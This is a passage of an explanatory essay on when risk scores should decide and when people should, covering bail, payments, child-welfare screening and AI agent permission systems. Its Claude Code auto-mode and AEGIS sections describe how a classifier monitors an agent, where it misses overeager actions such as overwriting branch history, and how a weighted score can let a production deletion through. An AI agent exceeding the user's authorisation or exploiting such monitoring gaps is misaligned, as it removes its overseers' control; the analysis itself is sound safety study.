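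The last assumption is that the system can only allow or block. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises the traditional method for giving a model no way to abstain when it is unsure. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) analyses a system that can also refer cases to a reviewer who never makes mistakes. If a review costs $1 and the other costs stay at $5 and $100, the single threshold splits into two. The system should allow below 1%, block above 80% and refer everything in between.

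That wide band supports human review, but how strongly depends on the cost and accuracy of reviews. The band shrinks as reviews become more expensive and disappears once a review costs about $4.76, slightly less than a wrong block. It also shrinks if reviewers make mistakes. People who want the score to decide usually think reviewers are too slow, expensive or error-prone for the band to be worth having.

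### Statistical prediction against expert judgement

The belief that experts add little to a good formula is much older than machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about forecasts such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. A clinician can make these forecasts by weighing the facts about a person informally, or a formula can combine the facts the same way every time. Meehl found only about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and they mostly favoured the formula.

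Later reviews covered far more studies. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) drew on 136 studies and concluded that mechanical prediction was almost always as good as informal prediction or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in a later preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that clinicians did better in no more than 5% of them.

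So in at least half the studies the formula had no substantial lead. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners' predictions, likewise found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. Equal accuracy supports letting the score decide almost as strongly as a lead would, because paying an expert to repeat a formula's work makes little sense if the formula is as accurate and costs almost nothing to run.

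The usual explanation is that people are good at noticing relevant facts but inconsistent at combining them. They give weight to a vivid detail in one case and overlook it in the next. In a study of parole by John Carroll and colleagues, interviewers rated how likely each prisoner was to commit an assault. Among those later convicted of new crimes, the ratings correlated with the seriousness of the crime at 0.27. A single fact, whether the person had used heroin, correlated with it at 0.45.

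These studies don't settle whether a payment system or a coding agent should let a score decide what to block. Most of them are about health and human behaviour, where nobody was trying to fool the formula, whereas a fraudster changes tactics as soon as a card stops working. They also compare predictions, and a better prediction leads to a better decision only if the threshold is right.

### The bail simulation

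*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, goes further and compares decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In New York, the law told judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict this risk, using part of a dataset of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The model used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race or sex.

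They then simulated a policy that jails defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the highest. If the policy jailed as many people as the judges had, failures to appear fell by up to 24.7%. If it allowed as many failures to appear as the judges had, it jailed up to 41.9% fewer people. The judges seemed to miss many of the riskiest defendants. They released nearly half of those the model rated in the riskiest 1%. Of these released defendants, 56% failed to appear, compared with about 15% of all released defendants.

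This comparison is difficult because jailed defendants have no chance to miss a court date, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. Researchers call this gap in the data *selective labels*. The headline figures are based on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. If judges jailed people for good reasons that don't appear in the data, such as a defendant's behaviour in the courtroom, this assumption makes the model look better than it is.

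Kleinberg and colleagues therefore ran a second test that needs no guesses about jailed defendants. The courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much stricter than others. The test starts with the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, since the outcomes of all these people are known. It then uses the model's scores to select the riskiest of them for jail until the failure rate is as low as a stricter group's. Matching the second most lenient fifth this way required jailing only about half as many additional people as those judges did.

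This is strong evidence that the model ranked defendants better than the judges did, at least among those whom lenient judges release. It is weaker evidence for letting the model decide. No court ran the policy, and the main results count only failures to appear, while a judge may also have cared about violence or a defendant losing a job. Kleinberg and colleagues still found gains when they tried several other outcomes, including violent crime, but they couldn't observe everything a judge might value. The simulation also compares the model with judges who had not seen its predictions, so we don't know whether a judge who had seen them would do better than the model or a judge alone.

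### Payments and sign-ins

In card payments, scores have decided for decades because people could not decide in time. When a customer taps a card, the shop's request goes through a card network to the bank that issued the card, which has a second or two to answer. Visa said in 2019 that it had handled more than 127 billion transactions the year before and had scored each of them in about a millisecond for the banks to use. At one minute each, reviewing those roughly 350 million transactions a day would take about 700,000 people working every day. Reviewing only the riskiest 1% would take about 7,000 people, which a large industry could afford, but those customers would still have to wait at the till during the review.

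Stripe, which processes online payments for shops, gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 99. Its documentation in 2025 described scores from 65 to 74 as elevated risk and scores of 75 or more as high risk. By default, Stripe blocked high-risk payments and let elevated-risk ones through. Shops on a paid plan could move the cut-off or send payments to a person for review.

To check whether 75 is the right cut-off, a shop has to find out how often payments with that score are fraudulent. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a programming tutorial on card fraud, notes that the system must accept or reject a payment before anyone knows whether it is legitimate. If the payment is blocked, the shop usually never finds out, which is the same problem as with bail. The shop would have to let a few of the payments it would otherwise block go through to learn how often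 they are fraudulent.

Sign-in systems attach milder consequences to the score. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, which many companies use for staff logins, rates each sign-in as low, medium or high risk based on how likely it is to come from someone other than the account's owner. An administrator chooses which level triggers a response. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation recommended asking for a second login factor when a sign-in was medium or high risk, and requiring a secure password change when the account as a whole looked high-risk.

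The score still decides here without a person, but a false alarm takes an honest employee only a few seconds to clear with a phone. In the formula, a small *c*_FP means a low threshold, so the system can challenge many harmless sign-ins to catch one attacker. A false alarm does much more harm to employees who have never set up a second factor, because the system blocks them.

### Auto mode: a model that approves an agent's commands

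Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's commands, is the best-documented case of letting a model decide. Anthropic built it because manual approval had become a formality, with users approving 93% of the requests they saw. By the summer of 2026, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. For those users, the realistic alternative to the classifier was to run commands without any check.

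Read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, and the user can undo those edits through version control. A user's own narrow rules, such as one that allows a particular test command, still apply. But auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because such a rule would let an agent do almost anything without review. Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and requests to launch helper agents generally go to the classifier.

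Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that a narrow allow rule may match the start of a command and let through a destructive option further along. Users can prevent this with a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands, but each command is then delayed while the classifier checks it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved, and the results because they may contain text from an attacker. Suppose a file instructs the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still block the agent's command because the command sends passwords to an address the user never mentioned.

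This partly answers the objection that text can sway a learned score, but it also withholds information the classifier sometimes needs. If a user asks the agent to "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Showing it only the agent's actions led to the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

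*The error rates.* In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates on three test sets, both for the classifier's quick first stage alone and with the slower second stage added:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
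| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised, as with the deleted branches. The 52 examples came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set is small because such actions are rare and someone has to catch them. A miss rate of 17% means about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss more of those.

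The synthetic thefts include posting sensitive data to a website, pushing code to an untrusted server and hiding passwords in web addresses. The classifier missed fewer of these, probably because sending secrets to a stranger looks wrong whatever the user asked for. In most of the missed overeager actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. It treated requests like "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history on the server, which the user had not agreed to.

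The cost formula can also help judge whether the second stage is worthwhile in a system that reports no probabilities. In the invented case of a million actions, 100 of them harmful, the second stage prevents about 81,000 false blocks but adds about ten misses, so it is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false block. If 10,000 of the million actions were harmful, that limit would fall to about 77 times.

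False blocks do little harm in this system, since the agent usually finds another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If a false block wastes ten seconds, 7,800 of them waste about 22 hours. Many mistakes in a hobby project take less time than that to repair, but recovering from the loss of a company's production database could easily take more.

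Anthropic calls Claude Code's auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for those who carefully review every action. It says the classifier should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. Anthropic made it the default in August 2026, based partly on a study with 1,053 paid testers, but still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

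Written rules also take precedence over the classifier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that if a user says "don't push" in conversation, the classifier will treat that as a reason to block. But the classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so the instruction can be lost when the program shortens a long session. The documentation recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee. Some prohibitions inside the classifier, such as the one on data theft, apply even if the user asks for the action, although a language model still has to recognise that an action falls under them.

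Even the customers Anthropic chose to feature set similar limits on what the classifier decides. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed three companies for *Running auto mode in production*, published on Anthropic's website. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use written rules to ban the most dangerous commands, including those that delete whole folders. At Gusto, a software company, one engineer leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production systems. A manager at Garner Health stopped auto mode from approving emails and chat messages to other people. Because Anthropic chose these customers, their satisfaction is weak evidence about typical users.

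The March figures describe the classifier at launch, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By late 2026 the default model was Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic had added new rules and had outside firms test later versions.

### Whose costs the threshold counts

Critics of automatic decisions object that an average cost doesn't show which customers the mistakes affect. A system with a false-positive rate of 0.4% could block 0.4% of every customer's legitimate payments, or it could block 0.2% for nine customers in ten and 2.2% for the tenth, who perhaps travels often or has recently moved to the country. The bank's total is the same in both cases, and the formula doesn't account for how the mistakes are distributed.

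The threshold also depends on whose losses the bank counts. With Elkan's figures, wrongly refusing a legitimate $500 payment costs the bank $30, and the threshold is about 5.5%. Suppose the payment is the customer's rent and the refusal costs her $180 in late fees. If the bank counts her loss as well, a wrong refusal costs $210 and the threshold rises to about 29%. If the model gives the payment a 10% chance of fraud, the bank should refuse it under the first calculation and approve it under the second, even though the score is the same.

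Supporters answer that this argument is possible because the threshold is explicit. Anyone with access to it can ask what weighting of the two kinds of error would justify it, propose another weighting and test the resulting threshold on past cases. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* notes that when the weighting changes, the operator can adjust the threshold without retraining the model. Judges also have thresholds, but nobody can read them, and in the bail data they varied greatly from judge to judge. Kleinberg and colleagues could also test a fairness condition in simulation, before anyone was affected. When they required the policy to keep the share of Black and Hispanic defendants among those jailed no higher than it was under the judges, almost all of the reduction in failures to appear remained.

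This reply works well for a system with a numeric score, but less well for auto mode. Anthropic lets users print the classifier's rules, edit them in ordinary prose and ask a model to criticise the changes, but its guide describes no number users can raise or lower. A hospital that considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false block can tell the classifier to be stricter about patient records, but it can't enter that ratio. It would also have to run its own tests to learn how the new wording changed the error rates.

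An explicit threshold also helps only the people who can see and change it. The shop can move Stripe's cut-off, but the customer whose payment fails may learn only that the card was declined. The operator can't tell from the threshold alone that one customer in ten suffers most of the false blocks. That requires measuring error rates separately for each group, which in turn requires knowing how many of the blocked payments were legitimate.

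## The case for a person who decides with the score in hand

When a bank refuses a customer's rent payment, she may know why the payment is legitimate, but if a score alone decides, she has nobody to tell. People who want a human to decide, with the score as one piece of evidence, make four arguments. These are often treated as a single argument, although different evidence would refute each one.

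A person can use facts the scoring model never received. A user of Claude Code, for example, can see the results of the agent's commands, which Anthropic withholds from the classifier.

Another reason to have a person decide is that the people affected can reason with them. An official with the authority to drop a Robodebt claim could have listened to a woman who had worked for only half the year, asked her for a payslip and dropped the claim.

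Supporters also hold that someone must answer for a serious decision. When a judge sends a man to prison, he can demand her reasons and a higher court can reject them. A model can't take responsibility, and its developers don't know who he is.

Finally, people and models may make different mistakes, in which case each can correct the other.

The arguments about missing facts and different mistakes are claims about accuracy, so they would fail if a fair test showed that the score alone did less harm than a person who had seen it. Most of the studies behind Meehl's conclusions don't provide that test because, like the bail simulation, they compare a formula with people working without it.

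The arguments about reasoning and responsibility would hold even if the model were more accurate. A defendant may have a right to put his case to someone who can change the result, just as he has a right to a trial even if a statistician could guess the verdict. But these two arguments don't always require a person to decide beforehand. A bank could block a payment automatically, offer the customer a quick appeal and make a named executive responsible for the threshold. That is probably enough when the bank can fix a wrong block within the hour, but not when the result is a month in jail, because an appeal can't give back the time.

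### The broken leg

Meehl's 1954 book also contains the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate, because the equation has no variable for broken legs, which are too rare to matter in the data used to build it.

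Invented figures show why a broken leg deserves so much weight. Suppose the equation puts the odds that the professor will go out at 9 to 1. If professors who stay at home are 500 times as likely to have just broken a leg as those who go out, the odds become 9 to 500, a chance of less than 2%. Suppose instead that a colleague says only that he looked tired, and that professors who stay at home are twice as likely to look tired. The odds become 9 to 2, which still leaves an 82% chance that he will go out. To reverse a 90% prediction, a fact has to be more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among those who go out.

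Meehl worried that people overrule formulas on weak evidence. In a 1989 review in *Science*, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. The argument that a person should decide because they know facts the score leaves out therefore holds only if that person can tell which of those facts are strong enough to overturn the score.

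### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Child protection is a good place to look for such people, because a caller's account of what has just happened to a child is often strong evidence that the model lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a learned score from 1 to 20. It came from two models, one predicting whether the county would remove the child from home and the other whether someone would report the child again. If the removal score reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

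The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown incorrect scores for some families. Most of the errors were small, but they created an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 27,575 records, one for each child in each of 11,802 reports, and left out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

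Workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but afterwards their choices followed the scores more closely. They didn't always obey the tool, though, and investigated 66% of the reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

Workers were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. They investigated reports that should have carried the mandatory label at nearly the same rate whatever the displayed score, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. When the displayed score was too high, workers showed much less sign of correcting it, except in the highest band.

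This is good evidence that experienced workers can protect children from a broken tool. It is weaker evidence that they can improve on a working one, because the study mainly judges workers by whether they agreed with the score the model would have given with the correct inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked whether an investigation led the county to offer the family services. In the 11 to 15 band, that happened in more than half of the investigations where the score was too low and in 15% of the others. But nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families they never visited, so the selective-labels problem remains.

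The workers also had two advantages. They could open the records the tool should have used to calculate the score, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. Someone hired in 2026 who has always had a score on the screen may not have the same habits.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a later field experiment, measured what happened to the children. It randomly assigned 4,681 children in a large Colorado county, by household, to either have a score available when a team discussed the report or not. Teams of about five social workers listened to the caller's account first and then checked the score. The score summarised the family's history, not the new allegation, and ran from 1 (less than a 0.5% chance of removal from home within two years) to 20 (a 48% chance). Workers didn't have to consult the score, but did so in at least 73%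 of decisions.

Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injury, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. An index of six kinds of hospital visit, chosen as signs of possible abuse or neglect, was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, a gap that chance would match or exceed just under 5% of the time if the score made no difference. The benefit is therefore likely but not certain.

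The benefit came from choosing better among children with similar scores, not from following the score. Teams investigated about as many children as before, and no more of those with high scores, but the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than the equivalent group without scores. Teams also mentioned custody and siblings more often in their notes, and used more words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a long family history, so they could focus more on whether the latest report showed a change. Nearly all the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

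The trial shows that a score can help people decide, but it doesn't show that people improve on the score, because state law ruled out having a group of children for whom the score alone decided. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, yet the county must investigate. Everyone can recognise that exception, but a written rule could catch it as reliably as a social worker.

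Grimon and Mills therefore simulated a policy of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made an assumption that favoured this policy: any child whom workers had investigated, but the policy would have skipped, would have done just as well without a visit. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, workers with scores still did slightly better than the policy, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Given the generous assumption, this is weak evidence in favour of the workers, but it can't settle whether they add anything to the score.

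They also describe a trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) of a similar tool in another agency. Discussions became slightly shorter, but the pandemic disrupted the trial, which was also too small to detect effects on the children.

### Whether people and models make different mistakes

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, measured how far human and machine errors overlap when judging whether an animal is present in images from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Individual people were right on 96.1% of the test images and the model on 97.2%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right on 99.4%.

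The model and the person were therefore both wrong on the same image only 0.6% of the time. The model was wrong on 2.8% of images, so people had the right answer for nearly four-fifths of its mistakes. Even a person slightly less accurate than the model could therefore greatly reduce errors, but it is hard to know which of them to trust on a given image.

Bondi and colleagues then asked people to judge images on which the model was unsure. People were more accurate when they were told only that the model had passed the image on, not what it had predicted. Seeing the prediction seems to have led some people to repeat the model's mistakes. If so, anyone who wants the person and the model to correct each other has a reason to hide the score until the person has formed a view. The Colorado teams did something similar by hearing the caller's account first.

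The Colorado trial also gives weak evidence that scores and workers can correct each other. Without scores, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and with scores the gap nearly disappeared. In the simulation, relying on the score alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers investigated, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, so the result for them could easily change in a larger study.

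### The condition in *State v. Loomis*

Courts have tried to establish in law that risk scores are advisory. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten, and he scored high on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment.

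Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its weights as a trade secret, so he couldn't check how it reached the scores. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) rejected his appeal on behalf of the state's supreme court. She reasoned that he could check the answers that went into the scores, such as his 12 previous arrests, and could give the judge who read the scores other evidence that they were wrong.

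The court allowed judges to consider the score, but not to use it to determine how severe a sentence is or whether the offender goes to prison. Nor may they treat it as the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. Reports must also include warnings to judges that the weights are secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that it needs regular updating.

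Loomis had also objected that COMPAS describes groups, while a sentence should fit an individual. Meehl quoted a similar objection to statistical prediction from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. Bradley accepted that a sentence determined by the score could raise a constitutional problem for this reason. But the objection can't be a reason to prefer judges in general, since a judge's sense of who will reoffend also comes from experience with other people.

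It is hard to tell whether a judge has kept the condition. Loomis's judge later said that he had used the scores only to corroborate his findings and would have passed the same sentence without them. The supreme court accepted that the scores had not been decisive. But few people can say reliably what they would have decided without a number they have already seen, and this judge was defending his own sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that the ruling permits judges to consider a score but not to rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in another concurrence, wanted judges to put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. That would help an appeal court, but a judge can also write good reasons for a decision that the score determined.

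Judges could provide better evidence by recording a provisional sentence before they open the score, because any later change would be visible. Researchers could also withhold scores at random, as in Colorado, or compare defendants just below the cut-off for "high risk" with those just above it. If prison sentences jumped at the cut-off, the label would be affecting outcomes. But these comparisons measure influence across many cases and can't establish whether the score affected Loomis's sentence.

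The condition is also ambiguous. There is no point in showing the judge a score that never changes a sentence, and whenever the score does change one, the sentence depended on it. The law professor Christopher Slobogin says that, all else being equal, a defendant with a high score is much less likely to get a minimum sentence or avoid prison, whatever instructions the judge receives (*State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica report republished by Urban Milwaukee).

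The most workable reading is that the score can tip a close case but can't support a sentence that the other evidence couldn't justify. An appeal court can check this by ignoring the score and asking whether the remaining reasons are enough. But those reasons may not be independent of the score. COMPAS draws largely on criminal history, including how often Loomis had gone back to custody while on parole, and the judge cited his record under supervision as a separate reason, so some of the same facts may have counted twice.

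### Reviewers who always agree

Critics reply that a person who always follows the score adds delay but no judgment. She uses no facts that the score leaves out and corrects none of its mistakes. A claimant can't change her decision by reasoning with her, and if she answers for it, she takes the blame for something she didn't really decide. Experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, suggest that many real reviewers come close to always following the score.

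Supporters of human review answer that this only counts against review that is set up badly. The Allegheny workers declined a third of the investigations that the tool marked as mandatory, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. The Colorado teams could read the new allegation, knew that the score left it out, and were free to disagree with the score. Reviewers have none of these advantages if they see only the score, or if they must justify every disagreement with it but no agreement.

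The answer is fair, but it can't be tested if its supporters blame every failure of human review on bad review. They need to say in advance what good review would achieve and then measure whether it does. Measuring how often reviewers agree with the score isn't enough. Suppose two reviewers each overrule a model in 15 of 1,000 cases, so both agree with it 98.5% of the time. If the first is right in 12 of her 15 cases and the second in only five of his, she removes nine mistakes overall and he adds five.

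Good review also takes time. In Colorado, about a quarter of the discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, which is more than an hour of staff time for a team of five. A county can spend that long deciding whether a child is in danger, but a bank can't do so for every card payment. A reviewer who has ten seconds for each case will probably follow the score.

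## The case for dividing the decision between rules, scores and people

If each review takes ten minutes, a bank can have people review only a few hundred card payments a day. Supporters of dividing the decision would use written rules for whatever the bank can state exactly, such as a ban on paying sanctioned accounts. A score would decide the clear cases, and people would decide the rest. This works only if the right cases reach a person and that person decides them better than the score would.

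### Two thresholds instead of one

The idea that a machine should hand over its hardest cases comes from early work on reading printed characters. Chow (1957) described a recognition system that gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. A rejection here means that the system declines to answer, not that it refuses a payment. In 1970 Chow published a rule for trading errors against rejections, which researchers now call Chow's rule or the *reject option*.

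*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining to answer has a loss of *c*, the classifier should answer only when one class has a probability above 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.2, a payment system would block payments with more than an 80% chance of fraud, allow those with less than a 20% chance and refer the rest to a person.

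This version treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but the same reasoning works when they differ. Take the earlier costs of $100 for a missed fraud and $5 for a wrong block, and add a review that costs $1 and is always right. For a payment with probability *p* of fraud, the expected costs are:

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | 100*p* |
| Block | 5(1 − *p*) |
| Review | 1 |

Review has a lower expected loss than allowing when 100*p* is more than 1, which means *p* is above 1%. It has a lower expected loss than blocking when 5(1 − *p*) is more than 1, which means *p* is below 80%. A person should therefore review every case where *p* is between 1% and 80%.

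The band is this wide only because the reviewer is perfect. Suppose instead that the reviewer never blocks a legitimate payment but catches only 13.6% of the fraudulent ones, the rate people managed in one test. The other 86.4% of frauds get through, so a review now costs 1 + 86.4*p*. It beats allowing when

1 + 86.4*p* < 100*p*, so *p* > 1/13.6, or about 7.4%

and it beats blocking when

1 + 86.4*p* < 5 − 5*p*, so *p* < 4/91.4, or about 4.4%.

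No payment can be above 7.4% and below 4.4%, so the review band is empty. The bank does best with a single threshold of about 4.8%, the same one it would use if it had no reviewers.

The same method gives the share of frauds, *d*, that a reviewer must catch for review to be worthwhile. Review is most valuable at the single threshold, where allowing and blocking both cost $4.76. A reviewer saves *d* × $4.76 there, which must exceed the review's $1 cost. So there is a band of scores worth reviewing only if *d* is above 21%.

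| Share of frauds the reviewer catches | Review if the chance of fraud is between |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | no band |
| 30% | 3.3% and 5.3% |
| 50% | 2.0% and 7.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% and 27% |
| 100% | 1% and 80% |

Even a small reviewer error rate removes most of the band. At a 50% chance of fraud, review by someone who misses one fraud in ten has an expected cost of $6, made up of the $1 fee and $5 in missed fraud, while blocking costs only $2.50. An imperfect reviewer should therefore see the payments near the single threshold rather than the most suspicious ones, which are what many queues send.

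If the reviewer also blocks some legitimate payments, the catch rate has to exceed that false-positive rate by more than 21 percentage points. The 21% figure applies only to these costs. If a review cost ten cents, a catch rate above 2.1% would be enough.

Like the single threshold, Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, which they never are in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the probabilities worsen the trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

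A more serious problem is a model that is confident and wrong. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the confidence threshold is guaranteed to improve accuracy on the cases a model keeps only if, for any range of confidence, the model is at least as accurate above that range as within it. On film ratings split by date, a confidence measure based on the number of past ratings broke this condition as often as picking cases at random did. There were plenty of old ratings, but tastes had changed. Similarly, a new kind of fraud may get a risk score of 0.5% because it resembles nothing in the training data, so no reviewer sees it.

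### Learning to defer

Chow's rule refers the cases the model is unsure about to a reviewer. This makes sense if the reviewer is equally good at every kind of case, but real reviewers rarely are. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposes *learning to defer*, in which developers train the model on the joint result of the model and the reviewer.

Reviewers should get the cases they judge better than the model does, even if the model is more confident about those cases than about others. Suppose a bank has 100 payments to overseas shops and 100 to landlords. The model classifies 70 of the overseas payments and 90 of the landlord payments correctly, while a reviewer would get 60 and 99 right. If the bank uses the model for everything, there are 40 mistakes. If it sends the reviewer the overseas payments, where the model is less reliable, the total rises to 50 because the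 reviewer is even worse at them. If it sends the reviewer the landlord payments instead, the total falls to 31.

In training, each past case counts towards the total loss as follows:

loss = (1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × (reviewer's loss)

Here *s* is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if the model decides it. Training with a reject option replaces the reviewer's loss with a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to learning to defer if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for a reviewer who is always right. Chow's rule is therefore a special case of learning to defer.

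Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at detecting a type without pigment. A reject option would send patients with this type to a doctor. If the doctor is worse than the model at detecting it, the model should decide even when its prediction is uncertain. Similarly, a model that treats a group more fairly than the reviewer does should send the reviewer fewer of that group's cases.

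The simplest version of learning to defer sets two thresholds to minimise the joint loss. A fuller version also uses the features of each case, so it can treat an overseas payment and a landlord payment differently even if both score 10%.

The experiments in *Predict Responsibly* produced joint decisions that were more accurate and less biased, but the reviewers were simulated. One was highly accurate, another strongly biased and a third inconsistent. Real data on people's decisions is hard to get, and a bank would need it for every kind of case, including those it normally decides automatically. The bank would also need to know whether each payment was fraudulent, which it often can't find out once it has blocked the payment. The training also assumes that the reviewer doesn't change, but someone who starts seeing only landlord payments may get better at them or stop paying attention.

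### What six agent designs let the score do

Several recent designs for controlling AI agents combine rules, scores and reviewers. They differ mainly in how much power they give the score.

AEGIS's *AGP-1 Risk Scoring & Decision Thresholds* (2026) specifies a system that scores an action only after a written policy has allowed it. The score is hand-weighted and runs from 0 to 10. Actions that score up to 2 go ahead, those up to 5 go ahead with extra monitoring, and those up to 8 need a person's approval. The system denies anything higher. It never scores an action that the policy has denied, so a low score can't override the policy.

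If a risk score can only tighten the rules, an attacker who lowers it gains nothing beyond what the rules already allowed. But the score also can't relax a rule that is too broad, such as the ban on deleting branches on the server.

AEGIS also shows how a weighted sum can give a dangerous action a low score. Suppose the policy lets a trusted agent with a clean record delete production data, and the agent does this for the first time. The most dangerous capability adds only 2 points, the most unusual behaviour adds 1.5, and a trust score of 0.95 adds about 0.1. The total is 3.6, so the deletion goes ahead without anyone approving it. In the specification's worked example, an agent that queries production logs at 3 a.m. scores 2.87. In a test case in the same document, a very similar request is supposed to score between 5 and 8 and go to a person. The specification reports no test results.

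AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* avoids this averaging for safety by setting a separate minimum that good marks elsewhere can't offset. A score from 0 to 100 measures how well an agent has performed over its last 50 actions and sets its level of permission, from reading only to full access with checks afterwards. Written policies still decide each action and deny by default, but promotion removes some of the bans, so the score helps determine which rules apply. An agent needs a sustained good record to be promoted and is demoted immediately after a safety failure.

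AWS reports no results for this design either. Fifty actions are also a short record for judging rare harm. An agent that caused harm in one action out of 50, on average, would still have about a 36% chance of completing 50 actions without any.

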